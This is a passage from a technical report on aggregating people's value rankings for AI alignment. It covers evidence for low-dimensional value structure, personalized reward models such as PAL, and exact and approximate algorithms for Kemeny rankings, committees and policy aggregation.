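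That figure is weak support for the circle, because almost any pattern satisfies the rule. Of the 1,024 possible patterns of ten 0s and 1s, 920 have a unique longest run of either 0s or 1s, so assigning the digits at random would give 90 per cent of students a position. A stricter test would count the students whose 1s form a single arc, which is true of only 90 patterns. Better evidence for the circle is that the program found the expected order and that students' positions explained 18 per cent of the variation in how religious they were. Even a perfect arc would not show how a student ranks the values, because a student who rates tradition above the sample average may still rank it last.

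People also seem to agree that the circle shows how values relate in meaning. Coelho and colleagues ran seven studies with 1,086 people in Britain and Brazil. In one, 109 students judged the similarity of every pair among 16 values, and a two-dimensional map reproduced the judgments well. But similarity in meaning only weakly predicts similarity in importance. They cite a correlation of −0.26 between how similar two values seem to people and how differently people rate their importance. They also point out that a family doctor may need both achievement and benevolence, which lie far apart on the circle. Someone who ranked those two values first and second would have a ranking that doesn't follow the circle.

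Milton Rokeach, whose scale dominated earlier research, asked people to rank values. Huismans and van Schuur write that this hindered the search for stable structures, and that Schwartz found his circle only after he switched to ratings. A developer who collects rankings therefore can't assume that the circle will reappear in them.

### Placing people and values in one plane

Unfolding is the closest match to the geometry that the voting algorithms use. It places both people and values on a map so that each person is closer to the values they rate higher. Coelho and colleagues cite work that found Schwartz's circle within individuals in Britain, the United States and Iran. These results are stronger evidence than a circle found in correlations, because the map has to reproduce each person's own profile.

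Researchers measure the fit of such a map by its stress, the square root of

(sum of squared errors in the distances) / (sum of squared distances).

When 3,272 residents of Mannheim in Germany rated values on two questionnaires, a two-dimensional unfolding, which maps people closer to the values they rate higher, had a stress of 0.17. This is a good fit by the standards of survey research. One direction on the map had a correlation of 0.50 with age, so the map was not an artefact. But a stress of 0.17 means that errors are typically about 17 per cent of the size of the distances, which can reverse the order of two values if one is 10 per cent farther from a person than the other.

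Such reversals are likely because the Mannheim respondents lie near the middle of the circle of values. Someone at the exact centre is equally far from every value on the circle, so near the centre a small change in position or rating can reorder many values. A map can therefore predict ratings well but still get many rankings wrong.

Exact two-dimensional structure would also allow at most 916 different rankings of ten values. A survey of several thousand people seems likely to produce more, since 3.6 million are possible, and the profile then could not fit in a plane. Even if it did fit, Kemeny's rule is NP-hard on two-dimensional profiles in general. So although the circle and the unfolding studies are useful for summarising people's values, they give no reason to expect easy computation.

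### Countries where the circle flattens

Some evidence suggests that people's values have a simpler structure in certain countries, which might make computation easier. *The Value Structure in Socioeconomically Less Developed European Countries* (Strack and Dobewall, 2012) describes a meta-analysis of 318 studies in which Steinmetz and colleagues sorted countries into eight clusters. In two of the clusters, the circle of values reduced to a single dimension, with universalism, benevolence, conformity, tradition and security on one side and power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation and self-direction on the other.

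Strack and Dobewall then analysed 98 national samples from the European Social Survey, collected in 33 countries between 2002 and 2008. They divided the variation in people's ratings among three sources:

- a general tendency to agree with every statement
- an axis from personal to social values
- an axis from growth, such as listening to people who are different, to protection, such as getting respect from others

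The growth–protection axis accounted for 22 per cent of the variation in Austria in 2002 but only 2 per cent in Turkey in 2008. The share was below 5 per cent in nine samples, which came from Hungary, Romania, Slovakia, Turkey and Ukraine. The axis's strength correlated at 0.76 with an index of socioeconomic development.

Suppose one dimension of this kind described people's ratings exactly, so that a person at position *t* on the axis gave value *i* the rating *a*ᵢ + *b*ᵢ*t*. The difference between the ratings of two values would then be linear in *t*, so it would change sign at most once. Ordering people by *t* would therefore give a single-crossing order, which makes Kemeny's rule easy to compute. The general tendency to agree does not affect this, because raising all of someone's ratings equally leaves their ranking unchanged.

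The real axes are much too weak for this. In Turkey in 2008, agreement accounted for 32 per cent of the variation, the personal–social axis for 10 per cent and the growth–protection axis for 2 per cent. More than half came from other sources, including careless answers and personal differences that neither axis captures. The personal–social axis explained about 15 per cent of the variation that could affect rankings, which excludes agreement. The Turkish data are "one-dimensional" only in the sense that the second axis almost vanished, and the first was still a weak predictor of any person's ranking. The finding is still a reason for developers not to assume that a map of values from one country applies in another.

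### Whether discussion brings rankings closer to an axis

People may come to share an axis by talking to each other. Jaeckle and colleagues describe single-crossing preferences as a form of consensus in which people disagree about the options but share an understanding of the underlying issue. They attribute a similar argument about single-peaked preferences to the philosopher Christian List and his colleagues.

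List and his colleagues tested this idea with Deliberative Polls, in which a random sample of citizens answers a questionnaire, discusses an issue using balanced briefing materials, and then answers again. They measured the largest share of participants whose rankings fitted a common axis. That share tended to rise after discussion, especially on issues that had received less public attention.

This is the most direct evidence that a developer could influence the structure of a vote, for instance by holding a discussion before people rank principles. However, exact algorithms that rely on an axis need every ballot to fit it, and a higher share can still leave some ballots out. With three options, some axis always fits at least two-thirds of voters, so even rankings with no shared structure score high. Policy proposals may also be easier to place on one axis than abstract values are. A discussion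 about medical requests might lead people to see a scale from permissive to cautious, but it is less clear what single scale could include privacy, honesty and fairness.

### Low dimensions in models of annotators

AI alignment researchers have begun to use similar geometry to model people who disagree about a language model's answers. *PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) represents each response and each person's ideal as a point, and assumes that people prefer responses closer to their ideal. To learn from few comparisons per person, it treats each person as a weighted mixture of *K* prototypes, which are typical sets of preferences learned from everyone's data.

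A small *K* builds a simple structure into the model. In one version of PAL, a person's score for a response is the weighted average of the prototypes' scores. With two prototypes, a person who puts weight *w* on the first gives a response the score

*w* × (first prototype's score) + (1 − *w*) × (second prototype's score).

This is again a straight line, now in *w*, so for any one prompt the model's predicted rankings are single-crossing whatever the data. With three prototypes, people have two independent weights, and majority cycles become possible. The same holds for low-rank reward models in general, which score a response as a weighted sum of a few shared reward functions, with different weights for each person. Evidence for low dimension therefore has to come from how well such a model predicts choices compared with models that have more or fewer prototypes, not merely from fitting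 one.

PAL does recover groups that researchers build into the data. Chen and colleagues created artificial users with two to six personas, such as an interest in art or mathematics, and accuracy approached 100 per cent as *K* approached the true number of personas. Varying the dimension of the space between 4 and 64 made little difference. In another test, they created two groups with different tastes by adding colour filters to images. PAL predicted 95.2 per cent of choices, compared with 75.4 per cent for a model with one shared preference.

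On real judgments of text summaries, extra prototypes did not help. Accuracy for people in the training data was 59.3 per cent with one prototype, 59.7 with five and 59.5 with ten. These results can't establish that people share one set of preferences, because the project that collected the data had kept only annotators who agreed well enough with the researchers' own judgments. Chen and colleagues conclude that such strict guidelines remove the differences that a model like PAL is meant to find.

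Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, tested PAL on 854 people who had chatted with language models about topics they chose. They selected prompts where personal taste might matter and comparisons on which several AI judges disagreed. PAL predicted between 54 and 61 per cent of choices correctly, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. In one of the two data sources, half of the users had given seven or fewer comparisons, so the low accuracy could be due to too little data as easily as to complicated preferences.

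| Work | Dimensions used | Found in the data or set in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Coelho and colleagues | 2 | set in advance, with a good fit |
| Strack and Dobewall | 2 axes and a tendency to agree | set in advance, though one axis nearly vanished in some countries |
| Chen and colleagues, artificial users | 4 to 64, with 1 to 8 prototypes | set in advance, and the best *K* matched the planted groups |
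| Chen and colleagues, text summaries | 1, 5 or 10 prototypes | set in advance, with no gain from more than one |

### How to test value rankings directly

None of these studies of values and annotators checked whether people's complete rankings were single-peaked, single-crossing or Euclidean. The simplest check is to count the different rankings, which a developer could do with existing data. In the Model Spec survey, people ranked four responses to each prompt, so 24 rankings were possible. If more than 7 occur for a prompt, the rankings are not single-crossing. If more than 8 occur, they are not single-peaked either, and if more than 18 occur, they are not Euclidean in two dimensions. For the five values in the Dutch energy consultation, which have 120 possible rankings, the corresponding limits are 11, 16 and 46. However, researchers inferred those rankings from other answers, so exceeding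 a limit might be due to the inference.

With hundreds of people, a few careless ballots are enough to exceed such limits. A more informative study would measure how many people fit a structure and compare that number with a suitable baseline:

1. Ask about 1,000 people to rank ten values in full, without ties, and show each person the values in a random order. Survey ratings are a poor substitute, because the European Social Survey uses only 21 questions with six possible answers for its ten values, which produces many ties.
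2. Fix Schwartz's circle before looking at the ballots, and count the people whose top values always form an arc. Only 2,560 of the 3,628,800 possible rankings do, so fewer than one in 1,000 random ballots would fit.
3. Generate artificial ballots in which each value is as popular as in the real data but people's opinions of different values are otherwise unrelated. If these fit as often as the real ballots, popularity alone explains the result.
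4. Have some participants repeat the task two weeks later. Someone who fits the circle once and not again may have made a mistake or may have no stable ranking.
5. Search for the pattern of three voters and eight alternatives that rules out a plane, and repeat the search after removing the people whose two rankings differ most.
6. Tally the majorities and look for cycles, since Kemeny's rule is easy whenever there are none.

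If 100 of the 1,000 people fitted the circle in step 2, that would be more than 100 times as many as expected by chance, and good evidence that the circle influences how people rank values. But an algorithm for circles could not handle the other 900 ballots.

Few people could rank 75 principles in full, but a developer could ask each group of participants to rank a different random set of ten. An axis that fit people's rankings of all 75 would also fit their rankings of any ten, so if the rankings of one set of ten clearly fit no axis, there is no axis for all 75.

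## Computing results when the structure is missing or inexact

A developer whose ballots fit no axis or voter order can often still compute Kemeny's rule. The first step is to tally the pairwise contests. If the majorities form a ranking, that ranking is the result. If they contain a cycle, the best method depends mainly on the number of alternatives.

### Short lists

With up to about 25 alternatives, a program can find a Kemeny ranking whatever the ballots look like. Suppose *x* comes last in a ranking of some set of alternatives. The disagreements that involve *x* depend only on which alternatives are above it, and their order makes no difference. The others should therefore be in their own best order. If best(*S*) is the smallest possible number of disagreements over the set *S*, then

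best(*S*) = the minimum, over all *x* in *S*, of [best(*S* without *x*) + the sum, over all other *y* in *S*, of the number of voters who prefer *x* to *y*].

1. Give every set with a single alternative a cost of zero.
2. Work through the sets of two, then three, and so on. For each set, try every member in last place, look up the stored cost of the rest, and keep the cheapest option.
3. After reaching the full set, read off its last alternative, then the last one of the set that remains, and so on up to first place.

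In the earlier example with 23 voters, majorities prefer *x* to *y* (12 to 11), *y* to *z* (13 to 10) and *z* to *x* (15 to 8). The best rankings of the pairs have 11 (*xy*), 10 (*yz*) and 8 (*zx*) disagreements with voters. For the full set, putting *x* last gives 10 + 12 + 8 = 30 disagreements, putting *y* last gives 8 + 11 + 13 = 32, and putting *z* last gives 11 + 15 + 10 = 36. The best ranking therefore puts *x* after the stored ranking *yz*, giving *yzx*.

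Schwartz's ten values have 1,024 subsets, and the program needs about 23,000 additions. Schwartz and colleagues' refined list of 19 values, published in 2012, has 524,288 subsets and needs about 45 million additions, which take a laptop about a second at most. But every further alternative doubles the table. With 30 alternatives it has over a billion entries and takes up about four gigabytes, and with 40 it would take up four terabytes. *An Analysis of Rank Aggregation Algorithms* (2014) reports that with random rankings, running time rose sharply between 6 and 12 universities, while the Borda count's grew almost linearly, though even 12 alternatives have only 4,096 subsets.

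Other hard rules are also manageable on short lists. A list of 19 principles has 524,288 subsets, so a program can score every possible committee and find the best one under the Chamberlin–Courant rule or proportional approval voting.

### Splitting a longer list

A longer list can often be split into shorter ones that are ranked separately. A Condorcet winner comes first in every Kemeny ranking, so a program can set it aside and look for another among the rest. If there is none, the program looks for the Smith set, the smallest set whose members all beat everything outside it. Every Kemeny ranking puts the members of this set above all the other options. Otherwise, some outsider would be ranked directly above a member, and swapping the two would match the majority's preference without changing the order of any other pair.

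Repeating this step divides the list into blocks, which the program can solve separately and then join. A developer who needs only the top principle can stop after the first block.

Lopsided majorities also allow the ranking problem to be split. If the winner of each of an alternative's pairwise contests gets at least three-quarters of the votes, every Kemeny ranking puts that alternative below everything that beats it and above everything it beats. Phung and Hamel (2024), in *Optimal Majority Rules and Quantitative Condorcet Properties of Setwise Kemeny Voting Schemes*, lower this threshold slightly for short lists, such as to 74 per cent for 14 alternatives. They also prove that with *m* alternatives, if more than a share 1 − 1/*m* of the voters prefer *x* to *y*, every Kemeny ranking puts *x* above *y*. For six alternatives, this requires more than five voters in six.

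Kemeny's rule can rank one principle below another even when four people in five prefer it. Suppose five people rank six principles, one as *ypqrsx*, two as *xypqrs* and two as *pqrsxy*. Four of the five prefer *x* to *y*, but *y* beats each of *p*, *q*, *r* and *s* by three votes to two, and each of those four beats *x* by the same margin. The only Kemeny ranking, *ypqrsx*, puts *y* first and *x* last. It has 20 pairwise disagreements with the five people's rankings, while any ranking with *x* above *y* has at least 21. A developer who adopts Kemeny's rule should be ready to explain such a result.

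A more powerful test looks at one pair at a time. Suppose a majority prefers *x* to *y*, but a ranking has *y* on top, then a group *Z*, then *x*. Moving *y* down to just below *x* gains the margin of *x* over *y* but loses the margins of *y* over the members of *Z*. Moving *x* up to just above *y* gains the same margin but loses those of the members of *Z* over *x*. If a weighted average of the two moves is an improvement, at least one of them must be. So no Kemeny ranking puts *y* above *x* if, for some weight *w* between 0 and 1,

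margin(*x*, *y*) > the sum, over every *z* that could lie between them, of max(0, *w* × margin(*y*, *z*) + (1 − *w*) × margin(*z*, *x*)).

Each pair that the test settles leaves fewer alternatives that could lie between other pairs, so the program repeats the test until nothing changes. Phung and Hamel (2025) developed this version in *Efficient space reduction techniques by optimized majority rules* and illustrate it with four voters and eight alternatives. Majorities alone separate only alternative 6 from the rest, placing it last. The test settles 24 of the 28 pairs and divides the list into the blocks {2, 3, 5, 8}, {1, 7}, {4} and {6}.

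The test can settle almost every pair and still leave a large block. In 100 artificial profiles with 500 alternatives and ten voters, it settled 98 per cent of the pairs in under half a second, but the largest block had 272 alternatives on average. Each voter in these profiles had only a 53 per cent chance of agreeing with a central ranking on the order of two alternatives next to each other in that ranking. When Phung and Hamel lowered this chance to 51 per cent, the test still settled 94 per cent of the pairs, but nearly all the alternatives stayed in one block.

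### Integer programs and measured times

For blocks that are too large for the table of subsets, the usual tool is an integer program. For each ordered pair (*x*, *y*), it has a variable that is 1 if *x* is above *y* and 0 if not. Exactly one of the two orders must hold for each pair. For any three alternatives, at least one of "*x* above *y*", "*y* above *z*" and "*z* above *x*" must hold, which rules out cycles. With 75 principles, there are 135,050 conditions on triples. A developer who must put one principle above another for legal reasons can fix the variable for that pair in advance.

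A solver first allows fractional values, which gives a lower bound on the number of disagreements. If the solution contains fractions, the solver picks a pair and explores each order as a separate branch. It drops a branch when its lower bound is no better than the best ranking found so far. This method, called branch and bound, always finds an optimal ranking given enough time.

Phung and Hamel combined their test with the commercial solver Gurobi and ran it on a laptop on the complete rankings in PrefLib. More than 5,300 profiles had at least 20 alternatives and had not already been broken up almost completely by majorities. With the solver limited to 300 seconds, the combined method solved all but four of these. The table shows average times for the profiles in which voters disagreed most.

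| Alternatives | Profiles | Average size of the largest block after splitting by majorities | Average total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–80 | 6 | 71 | 0.3 seconds |
| 81–120 | 51 | 97 | 0.9 seconds |
| 121–160 | 36 | 133 | 2.0 seconds |
| 161–700 | 199 | 126 | 2.2 seconds |
| 200–320 | 431 | 232 | 1.5 seconds |
| 321–1,080 | 569 | 314 | 3.5 seconds |

The last two rows cover profiles whose largest block had more than 200 alternatives, and the other rows cover the rest. Only four of 2,400 artificial profiles with 100 alternatives took longer than 300 seconds. All four had five voters whose rankings were close to random.

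These times suggest that a developer could compute a Kemeny ranking of 75 principles in seconds. However, value rankings could contain more cycles than the sports results and charts that make up many PrefLib profiles. *Kemeny median rankings with ties under constraints on the buckets* (Romano, Coraggio and colleagues, 2026) still describes exact methods as computationally demanding for a few hundred objects, especially when the judges disagree.

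Integer programs also work for committees, as in the random elections with 200 candidates that Elkind and colleagues solved.

### Profiles that almost have a structure

An algorithm is fixed-parameter tractable if its running time grows exponentially only with one chosen quantity, the parameter, and polynomially with everything else. The table-of-subsets algorithm is an example, with the number of alternatives as the parameter. The parameter can also be a profile's distance from some structure.

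One such distance is single-peaked width, the size of the largest group of near-duplicates that a program must merge before an axis fits. Suppose 75 items are 25 principles in three wordings each, every voter ranks the three wordings of a principle next to each other, and an axis fits the principles. A voter who prefers one wording of a principle to a wording of another principle then prefers all three to it. With an odd number of voters, majority preferences therefore put the 25 groups in order, leaving only the order within each group to find. The splitting method above does this without needing the width as an input.

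The width is more useful for the Chamberlin–Courant rule. Constantinescu and Elkind credit Cornaz, Galand and Spanjaard with extending the algorithm for single-peaked profiles to nearly single-peaked ones in 2012. An extended algorithm can move along the axis from group to group and try every possible selection within each. The number of non-empty selections grows from seven for a group of three wordings to more than a million for a group of 20.

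Another measure of distance is the number of voters who don't fit the axis. The program for Chamberlin–Courant can handle these exceptions if it keeps track of which of them the chosen set already represents. Ten exceptions multiply the work by about a thousand, which is manageable, and 20 by about a million. With 100, the method is useless. The program needs no axis if it treats every voter as an exception, so it can always compute a Chamberlin–Courant committee quickly for a panel of ten people.

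Kemeny's rule can still be hard to compute in the worst case when only a few voters break the structure. Any two rankings are single-crossing, so removing one voter from any three-voter profile leaves a single-crossing profile, and Peters proved that the rule is NP-hard for three voters. In a large survey, however, a few exceptions rarely matter. If 990 of 1,000 people fit an axis, the other ten can only change pairwise contests whose margin among the 990 is ten or less.

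Some measures of closeness don't help with Chamberlin–Courant either. Let *b* be the total number of positions by which voters' representatives fall below their first choices, which is small if nearly everyone can have their first choice in the committee. A program can guess the few committee members that are not first choices for everyone they represent, which takes about *m*^*b* attempts. With *m* = 75 principles, that is about 420,000 attempts for *b* = 3, but more than 10^18 for *b* = 10. *Parameterized Intractability for Multi-Winner Election* (2022) shows that the problem is W[1]-hard for this parameter, which is strong evidence that no fixed-parameter algorithm exists. The same holds for Monroe's rule.

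Ballots that fit one tree often fit several, and the choice of tree affects how long Chamberlin–Courant takes to compute. *Preferences Single-Peaked on a Tree* (2020) shows how to find a tree with the fewest tips or the fewest alternatives that are not tips. Its algorithms for Chamberlin–Courant are fast if either number is small.

*Fixed-Parameter Algorithms for Computing Kemeny Scores* (2010) uses the total number of disagreements as the parameter for Kemeny's rule and tests its search method on data including Formula One races, winter sports and web searches. This parameter is of little use for surveys because it grows with the number of voters. If 1,000 people split 900 to 100 on every pair of ten principles, there are at least 4,500 disagreements, even though the result is obvious.

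### Approximate rankings

If an exact method takes too long, a developer can accept a ranking whose number of disagreements with the ballots is at most a fixed multiple of the minimum. The simplest choice is the submitted ballot with the fewest disagreements, which has at most twice the minimum. The footrule method chooses the ranking whose positions differ least in total from those on the ballots. This ranking also has at most twice the minimum number of disagreements, because the total difference in position between two rankings is always between one and two times their number of disagreements.

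Pivot methods repeatedly split the alternatives. KwikSort, the best-known one, picks an alternative at random, puts everything that beats it above and everything else below, then does the same to each part. With the 23 voters, choosing *z* as the pivot gives the optimal ranking *yzx* with 30 disagreements, *x* gives *zxy* with 32, and *y* gives *xyz* with 36. Nir Ailon, Moses Charikar and Alantha Newman proved that KwikSort produces on average at most twice the minimum number of disagreements, and that taking the better of its result and a random ballot lowers the factor to 11/7.

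*Robust large-scale approximate solutions of the constrained Kemeny aggregation ranking problem* (Phung and Hamel, 2026) also lists guarantees for the two rules that require little computation.

| Method | Disagreements, compared with the minimum | Always puts a Condorcet winner first |
|---|---|---|
| Best single ballot | at most 2 times | no |
| Footrule | at most 2 times | no |
| KwikSort | at most 2 times on average | yes |
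| Copeland | at most 4 times | yes |
| Borda | at most 5 times | no |

These are worst cases. In the example, the Borda ranking *zyx* has 33 disagreements, only 10 per cent above the minimum. Phung and Hamel's methods usually come much closer to the minimum. One splits the list into blocks, solves those with at most 16 alternatives exactly and orders any larger blocks at random. On artificial profiles with 50 alternatives, it found an optimal ranking in all 100 cases with 20 voters. With five voters, it did so in only 26 of 100 cases, but the average excess over the minimum was about 0.15 per cent.

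A program can often improve an approximate ranking by reordering short stretches of it, because every unbroken stretch of a Kemeny ranking is a Kemeny ranking of the alternatives in it. The program can cut the ranking into stretches of ten, find the Kemeny ranking of each with a table of 1,024 subsets, shift the cuts by five places and repeat. This never makes the ranking worse, and the work in each round grows only in proportion to the length of the list.

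Claire Kenyon-Mathieu and Warren Schudy showed in 2007 that, for any fixed error above zero, such as 1 per cent, some polynomial-time algorithm finds a ranking within that error of the minimum number of disagreements. Such a collection of algorithms is called an approximation scheme. But the running time rises very steeply as the error shrinks, so the result has little practical use. If the minimum is 30 disagreements, an error below one in 30 means an exact solution, so algorithms can't reach very small errors quickly in general unless P equals NP.

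### Approximate committees

For Chamberlin–Courant, a greedy method starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the alternative that raises the score most. It reaches at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63 per cent, of the best possible score, because an alternative never adds more after the set has grown than it would have added before. At every step, adding all *k* members of the best committee would close the remaining gap to the best score, so at least one of them would close 1/*k* or more of it on its own. After *k* steps, at most (1 − 1/*k*)^*k* of the original gap is left, which is less than 1/*e*.

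In the example with five principles of increasing caution, the greedy method first takes *c*, with 13 points, and then adds *a* or *b* for a total of 16. The best pair, *b* and *d*, scores 17, so the greedy method reaches 94 per cent of the optimum, well above its guarantee of 75 per cent for two seats.

The guarantee applies to satisfaction and can look much worse when measured by dissatisfaction. Even if a committee could represent everybody, the greedy method might leave up to 37 per cent of people without a principle they approve. Unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time method can always keep the number of unrepresented people within a fixed factor of the minimum. When the minimum is zero, such a method would have to find a committee that represents everybody, which would solve the vertex cover problem.

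Still, the greedy method has an advantage over the exact rule because it never drops a principle as the list grows, whereas the exact rule drops *c* when the list goes from one principle to two. A developer who expects to extend a menu of responses later might therefore choose the greedy method as a rule in its own right.

### Defending the result in public

An approximation may lack the properties that justified the original rule. If a developer chooses Kemeny's rule because it respects majorities and is separable, but then publishes Copeland's or Borda's ranking, they have in effect switched to a rule that lacks one of those properties. Splitting the list into blocks before approximating prevents some of this loss, because a Condorcet winner stays first and no block moves above one that beats it.

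A small error can also change the top priority. In the five-principle example, the best ranking puts *c* first and has 17 disagreements, while the best ranking with *b* first has 18. An algorithm guaranteed to come within 6 per cent of the minimum could return either, even though *c* beats every other principle by majority.

Exact results can be ambiguous too. In Phung and Hamel's profile with four voters and eight alternatives, eight different rankings are optimal, each with 35 disagreements. Alternative 3 comes first in two of them and second, third or fourth in the others. A solver normally returns only one, and someone who takes it as the outcome of the vote would think the ballots had settled alternative 3's place. The developer can check whether two conflicting principles are tied in this way by running the solver twice, once with each order fixed, and comparing the total disagreements.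 They could then publish only the order that all optimal rankings share, or apply a tie-break announced before the vote.

Romano and colleagues point out that if 51 of 100 judges prefer *a* to *b*, Kemeny's rule ranks *a* first even when it is allowed to return ties. A related method that compares each pair with the share of judges on each side would declare them tied. A developer who thinks 51 to 49 is too close to set a priority should choose such a method before the vote, because more computation won't make Kemeny's rule return a tie here.

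An outsider can often check an exact result without repeating the search. For the 23 voters, a ranking that followed the majority in all three contests would have 29 disagreements, the sum of the three minorities. The majorities form a cycle, so every ranking must go against at least one of them, which adds at least 1 disagreement because the narrowest margin is 1. The ranking *yzx* has exactly 30 disagreements, so no ranking has fewer.

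Longer lists may need several cycles. In the vote with three people and six alternatives that Peters uses as a building block, every contest is two to one, so the smaller sides add up to 15. Peters identifies three cycles that have no pair in common:

- *d* beats *a*, *a* beats *b*, and *b* beats *d*
- *e* beats *b*, *b* beats *c*, and *c* beats *e*
- *f* beats *c*, *c* beats *d*, and *d* beats *f*

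Every ranking must go against at least one majority in each cycle, so no ranking can have fewer than 18 disagreements. The ranking *abcdef* has 18, so these three lines and the table of pairwise results are enough to prove that it is optimal.

When a solver finds the optimum without branching, linear programming theory guarantees a proof of this kind, though the cycles may overlap and carry fractional weights. For any pair, the weights of the cycles through it add up to at most the pair's margin, and the weights of all the cycles add up to the smallest total margin that a ranking can override. Phung and Hamel report that the standard program routinely reached a whole-number solution before branching in their tests, so short proofs may be common in practice. If the solver has to branch, the proof needs a bound for every branch and can become enormous.

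Such a proof also protects against software errors. Commercial solvers calculate with rounded numbers, and Phung and Hamel warn that they often return slightly worse solutions in difficult cases. Many faster heuristics rely on random choices, so two runs on the same ballots can give different rankings. Romano and colleagues avoid this with a deterministic method, but a repeatable result may still not be optimal.

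Whether the hardness still matters depends on what people expect of a voting rule. On one view, it is enough that solvers find the optimal ranking in seconds on nearly all real data, because the amount of computation doesn't make the ranking any less optimal and few people recount an election themselves. On another view, the people a rule binds should be able to verify its result, which anyone can do for a Borda count but not for a Kemeny ranking published without a proof.

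A published proof meets much of this second demand. Any newspaper or advocacy group could use the pairwise tallies and a list of cycles to confirm the result in a spreadsheet, without anyone having to reveal their ballot. But people can check a proof without understanding why a principle ranked where it did. "It received the most points" is a simpler explanation than one about cycles, and some participants may reasonably prefer a rule they can explain to others.

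Verification is hardest when the solver runs out of time, because a developer who can choose when to stop the search, or which of several rankings to publish, has some control over the outcome. The developer can give up that control by announcing the time limit, the tie-break and a simpler fallback rule before anyone votes.

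## Aggregating when the alternatives are too many to list

All the methods so far start from a written list of alternatives, and "polynomial" describes how their running time grows with the length of that list. This suits a vote on five policies or 75 principles. But a developer may want to choose among all the answers a model could give, the ways it could behave, or the constitutions that a set of principles allows. A rule that is easy to compute from a written list can be impossible to run on sets this large. The developer also has other problems to solve before computing a winner, such as finding good candidates and learning what people think of them.

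### A billion constitutions

Suppose people decide whether to include each of 30 principles in a constitution. Every combination of yes and no is a possible constitution, so there are 2^30, or about 1.07 billion, to choose from. The Borda count needs only one pass over the ballots, but each ballot would have to rank all of these constitutions and would take up about four gigabytes. Nobody could fill one in, and each further principle would double the ballot's length.

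The obvious alternative is to hold 30 separate majority votes. This works if people's opinions of each principle don't depend on the others and if every combination makes sense. The first condition fails if, for example, someone accepts "refuse when in doubt" only in a constitution that also contains "explain every refusal". The second fails for these three principles:

- *p*: answer every question about medicines in full
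- *q*: never give information that could help someone do harm
- *r*: treat dangerous combinations of medicines as information that could help someone do harm

Suppose a model can follow any two of the principles *p*, *q* and *r*, but not all three. One person accepts *p* and *q*, another *q* and *r*, and a third *p* and *r*. Each principle wins by two votes to one, so voting on them separately produces an inconsistent constitution that nobody proposed.

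Judgment aggregation is the study of such votes on linked statements. Rankings are a special case where each statement has the form "*a* ranks above *b*" and only some combinations of answers form a ranking. Condorcet's cycle has the same pattern as the example, since each of its three voters accepts two of the three statements "*a* above *b*", "*b* above *c*" and "*c* above *a*".

A natural remedy is to adopt the consistent set of answers that has the fewest disagreements with people's own answers. For rankings, this is Kemeny's rule, so the general problem is NP-hard. With 30 principles, a computer could still score all of the roughly one billion combinations, because each score depends only on 30 vote totals. With 75 principles, there are about 4 × 10^22 combinations, so it would need a method, such as integer programming, that avoids trying them all.

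### Ranking policies by volume

*Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) considers a system that moves between states and chooses an action in each. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and people assign different rewards to each action in each state. A policy's occupancy measure records how often the system takes each action in each state, so a person's average reward is a weighted sum of these frequencies. The possible occupancy measures form a polytope, a flat-sided solid in many dimensions.

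Alamdari and colleagues measure the share of the polytope's volume that a person likes less than a given policy, instead of counting the alternatives the person ranks below it. Doubling all of someone's rewards doesn't change this share, but it would double that person's influence on a sum of rewards.

In the simplest case, there is one state with three possible responses, and the policies fill a triangle. Suppose three people each want a different response to be given as rarely as possible. If the system gives each response a third of the time, everyone prefers this policy to 4/9 of all policies. No policy does better for the person it serves worst, because every policy gives some response at least a third of the time. In general, Alamdari and colleagues prove that there is a policy that everyone prefers to at least 1/e, or about 37 per cent, of all policies, however many people there are.

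The easy and hard rules are not the ones that a written list would suggest.

| Rule | What it looks for | Finding the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional veto core | a policy that no group can block, when *x* per cent of people may veto *x* per cent of policies | polynomial |
| Maximum quantile | the policy whose lowest standing with any person is as high as possible | polynomial |
| Approval, low threshold | most approvals, when people approve policies that beat up to 37 per cent of the others | polynomial |
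| Approval, high threshold | the same, when an approved policy must beat more than 7/8 of the others | NP-hard |
| Plurality | the policy that is best for the most people | NP-hard, even to approximate |
| Borda | the highest average standing | open, suspected NP-hard |

The polynomial results rely on a randomised method for estimating volumes. For instance, to find a policy in the veto core, a program goes through the *n* people in turn and removes the 1/*n* of the volume that each likes least.

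When the alternatives can be listed, plurality is the simplest voting rule because it only counts first choices. When the alternatives are policies too numerous to list, a program must find the largest group of people who share a best policy. Unless P equals NP, any polynomial-time algorithm can miss the highest plurality score by a factor that grows almost as fast as the square root of the number of people.

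Alamdari and colleagues tested these rules on a simulated system that monitors five warehouses, using integer programs for the approval and Borda rules. The Gini index measures inequality between people's rewards, with 0 meaning that all rewards are equal. Nash welfare is the geometric mean of the rewards, which falls sharply if anyone gets very little.

| Rule | Gini, 5 people | Nash welfare, 5 people | Gini, 10 people | Nash welfare, 10 people |
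|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest sum of rewards | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| Best for the worst-off | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Approval, 90% threshold | 0.08 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.67 |
| Borda | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| Maximum quantile | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.65 |

The two rules that compare raw rewards did badly because the simulated people used different scales. With ten people, maximum quantile gave the most equal result, but Borda had slightly higher Nash welfare.

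The method needs a list of states, and here there were only 243, each with six actions. For a language model, the state is the text so far. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words) has 2.5 billion possible states after two tokens. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) applies a similar decision process to text by treating each token as a public decision, but a program can explore only a tiny part of the tree of possible texts.

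### Asking a language model for the next statement

Another approach is to have a language model write the candidates. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) does this to summarise the opinions of *n* people in *k* statements. Generative queries are used to find the statement that a group of a given size would rate as highly as possible, and discriminative queries are used to predict one person's rating of one statement.

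1. Request the statement that some *n*/*k* of the remaining people would all rate as highly as possible.
2. Add it to the list, and set aside the *n*/*k* people who rate it highest.
3. Repeat until the list has *k* statements.

If the queries are answered perfectly, the result satisfies balanced justified representation. This means that no group of *n*/*k* or more people all rate some other statement at or above a given level while all rating their assigned statements below it. Suppose such a group existed, and consider the first member the process set aside. The whole group was still available just before then, so the query would have returned a statement that *n*/*k* people rated at or above that level. The member was one of the people assigned to that statement, so they rated their assigned statement at least that highly, which contradicts the assumption.

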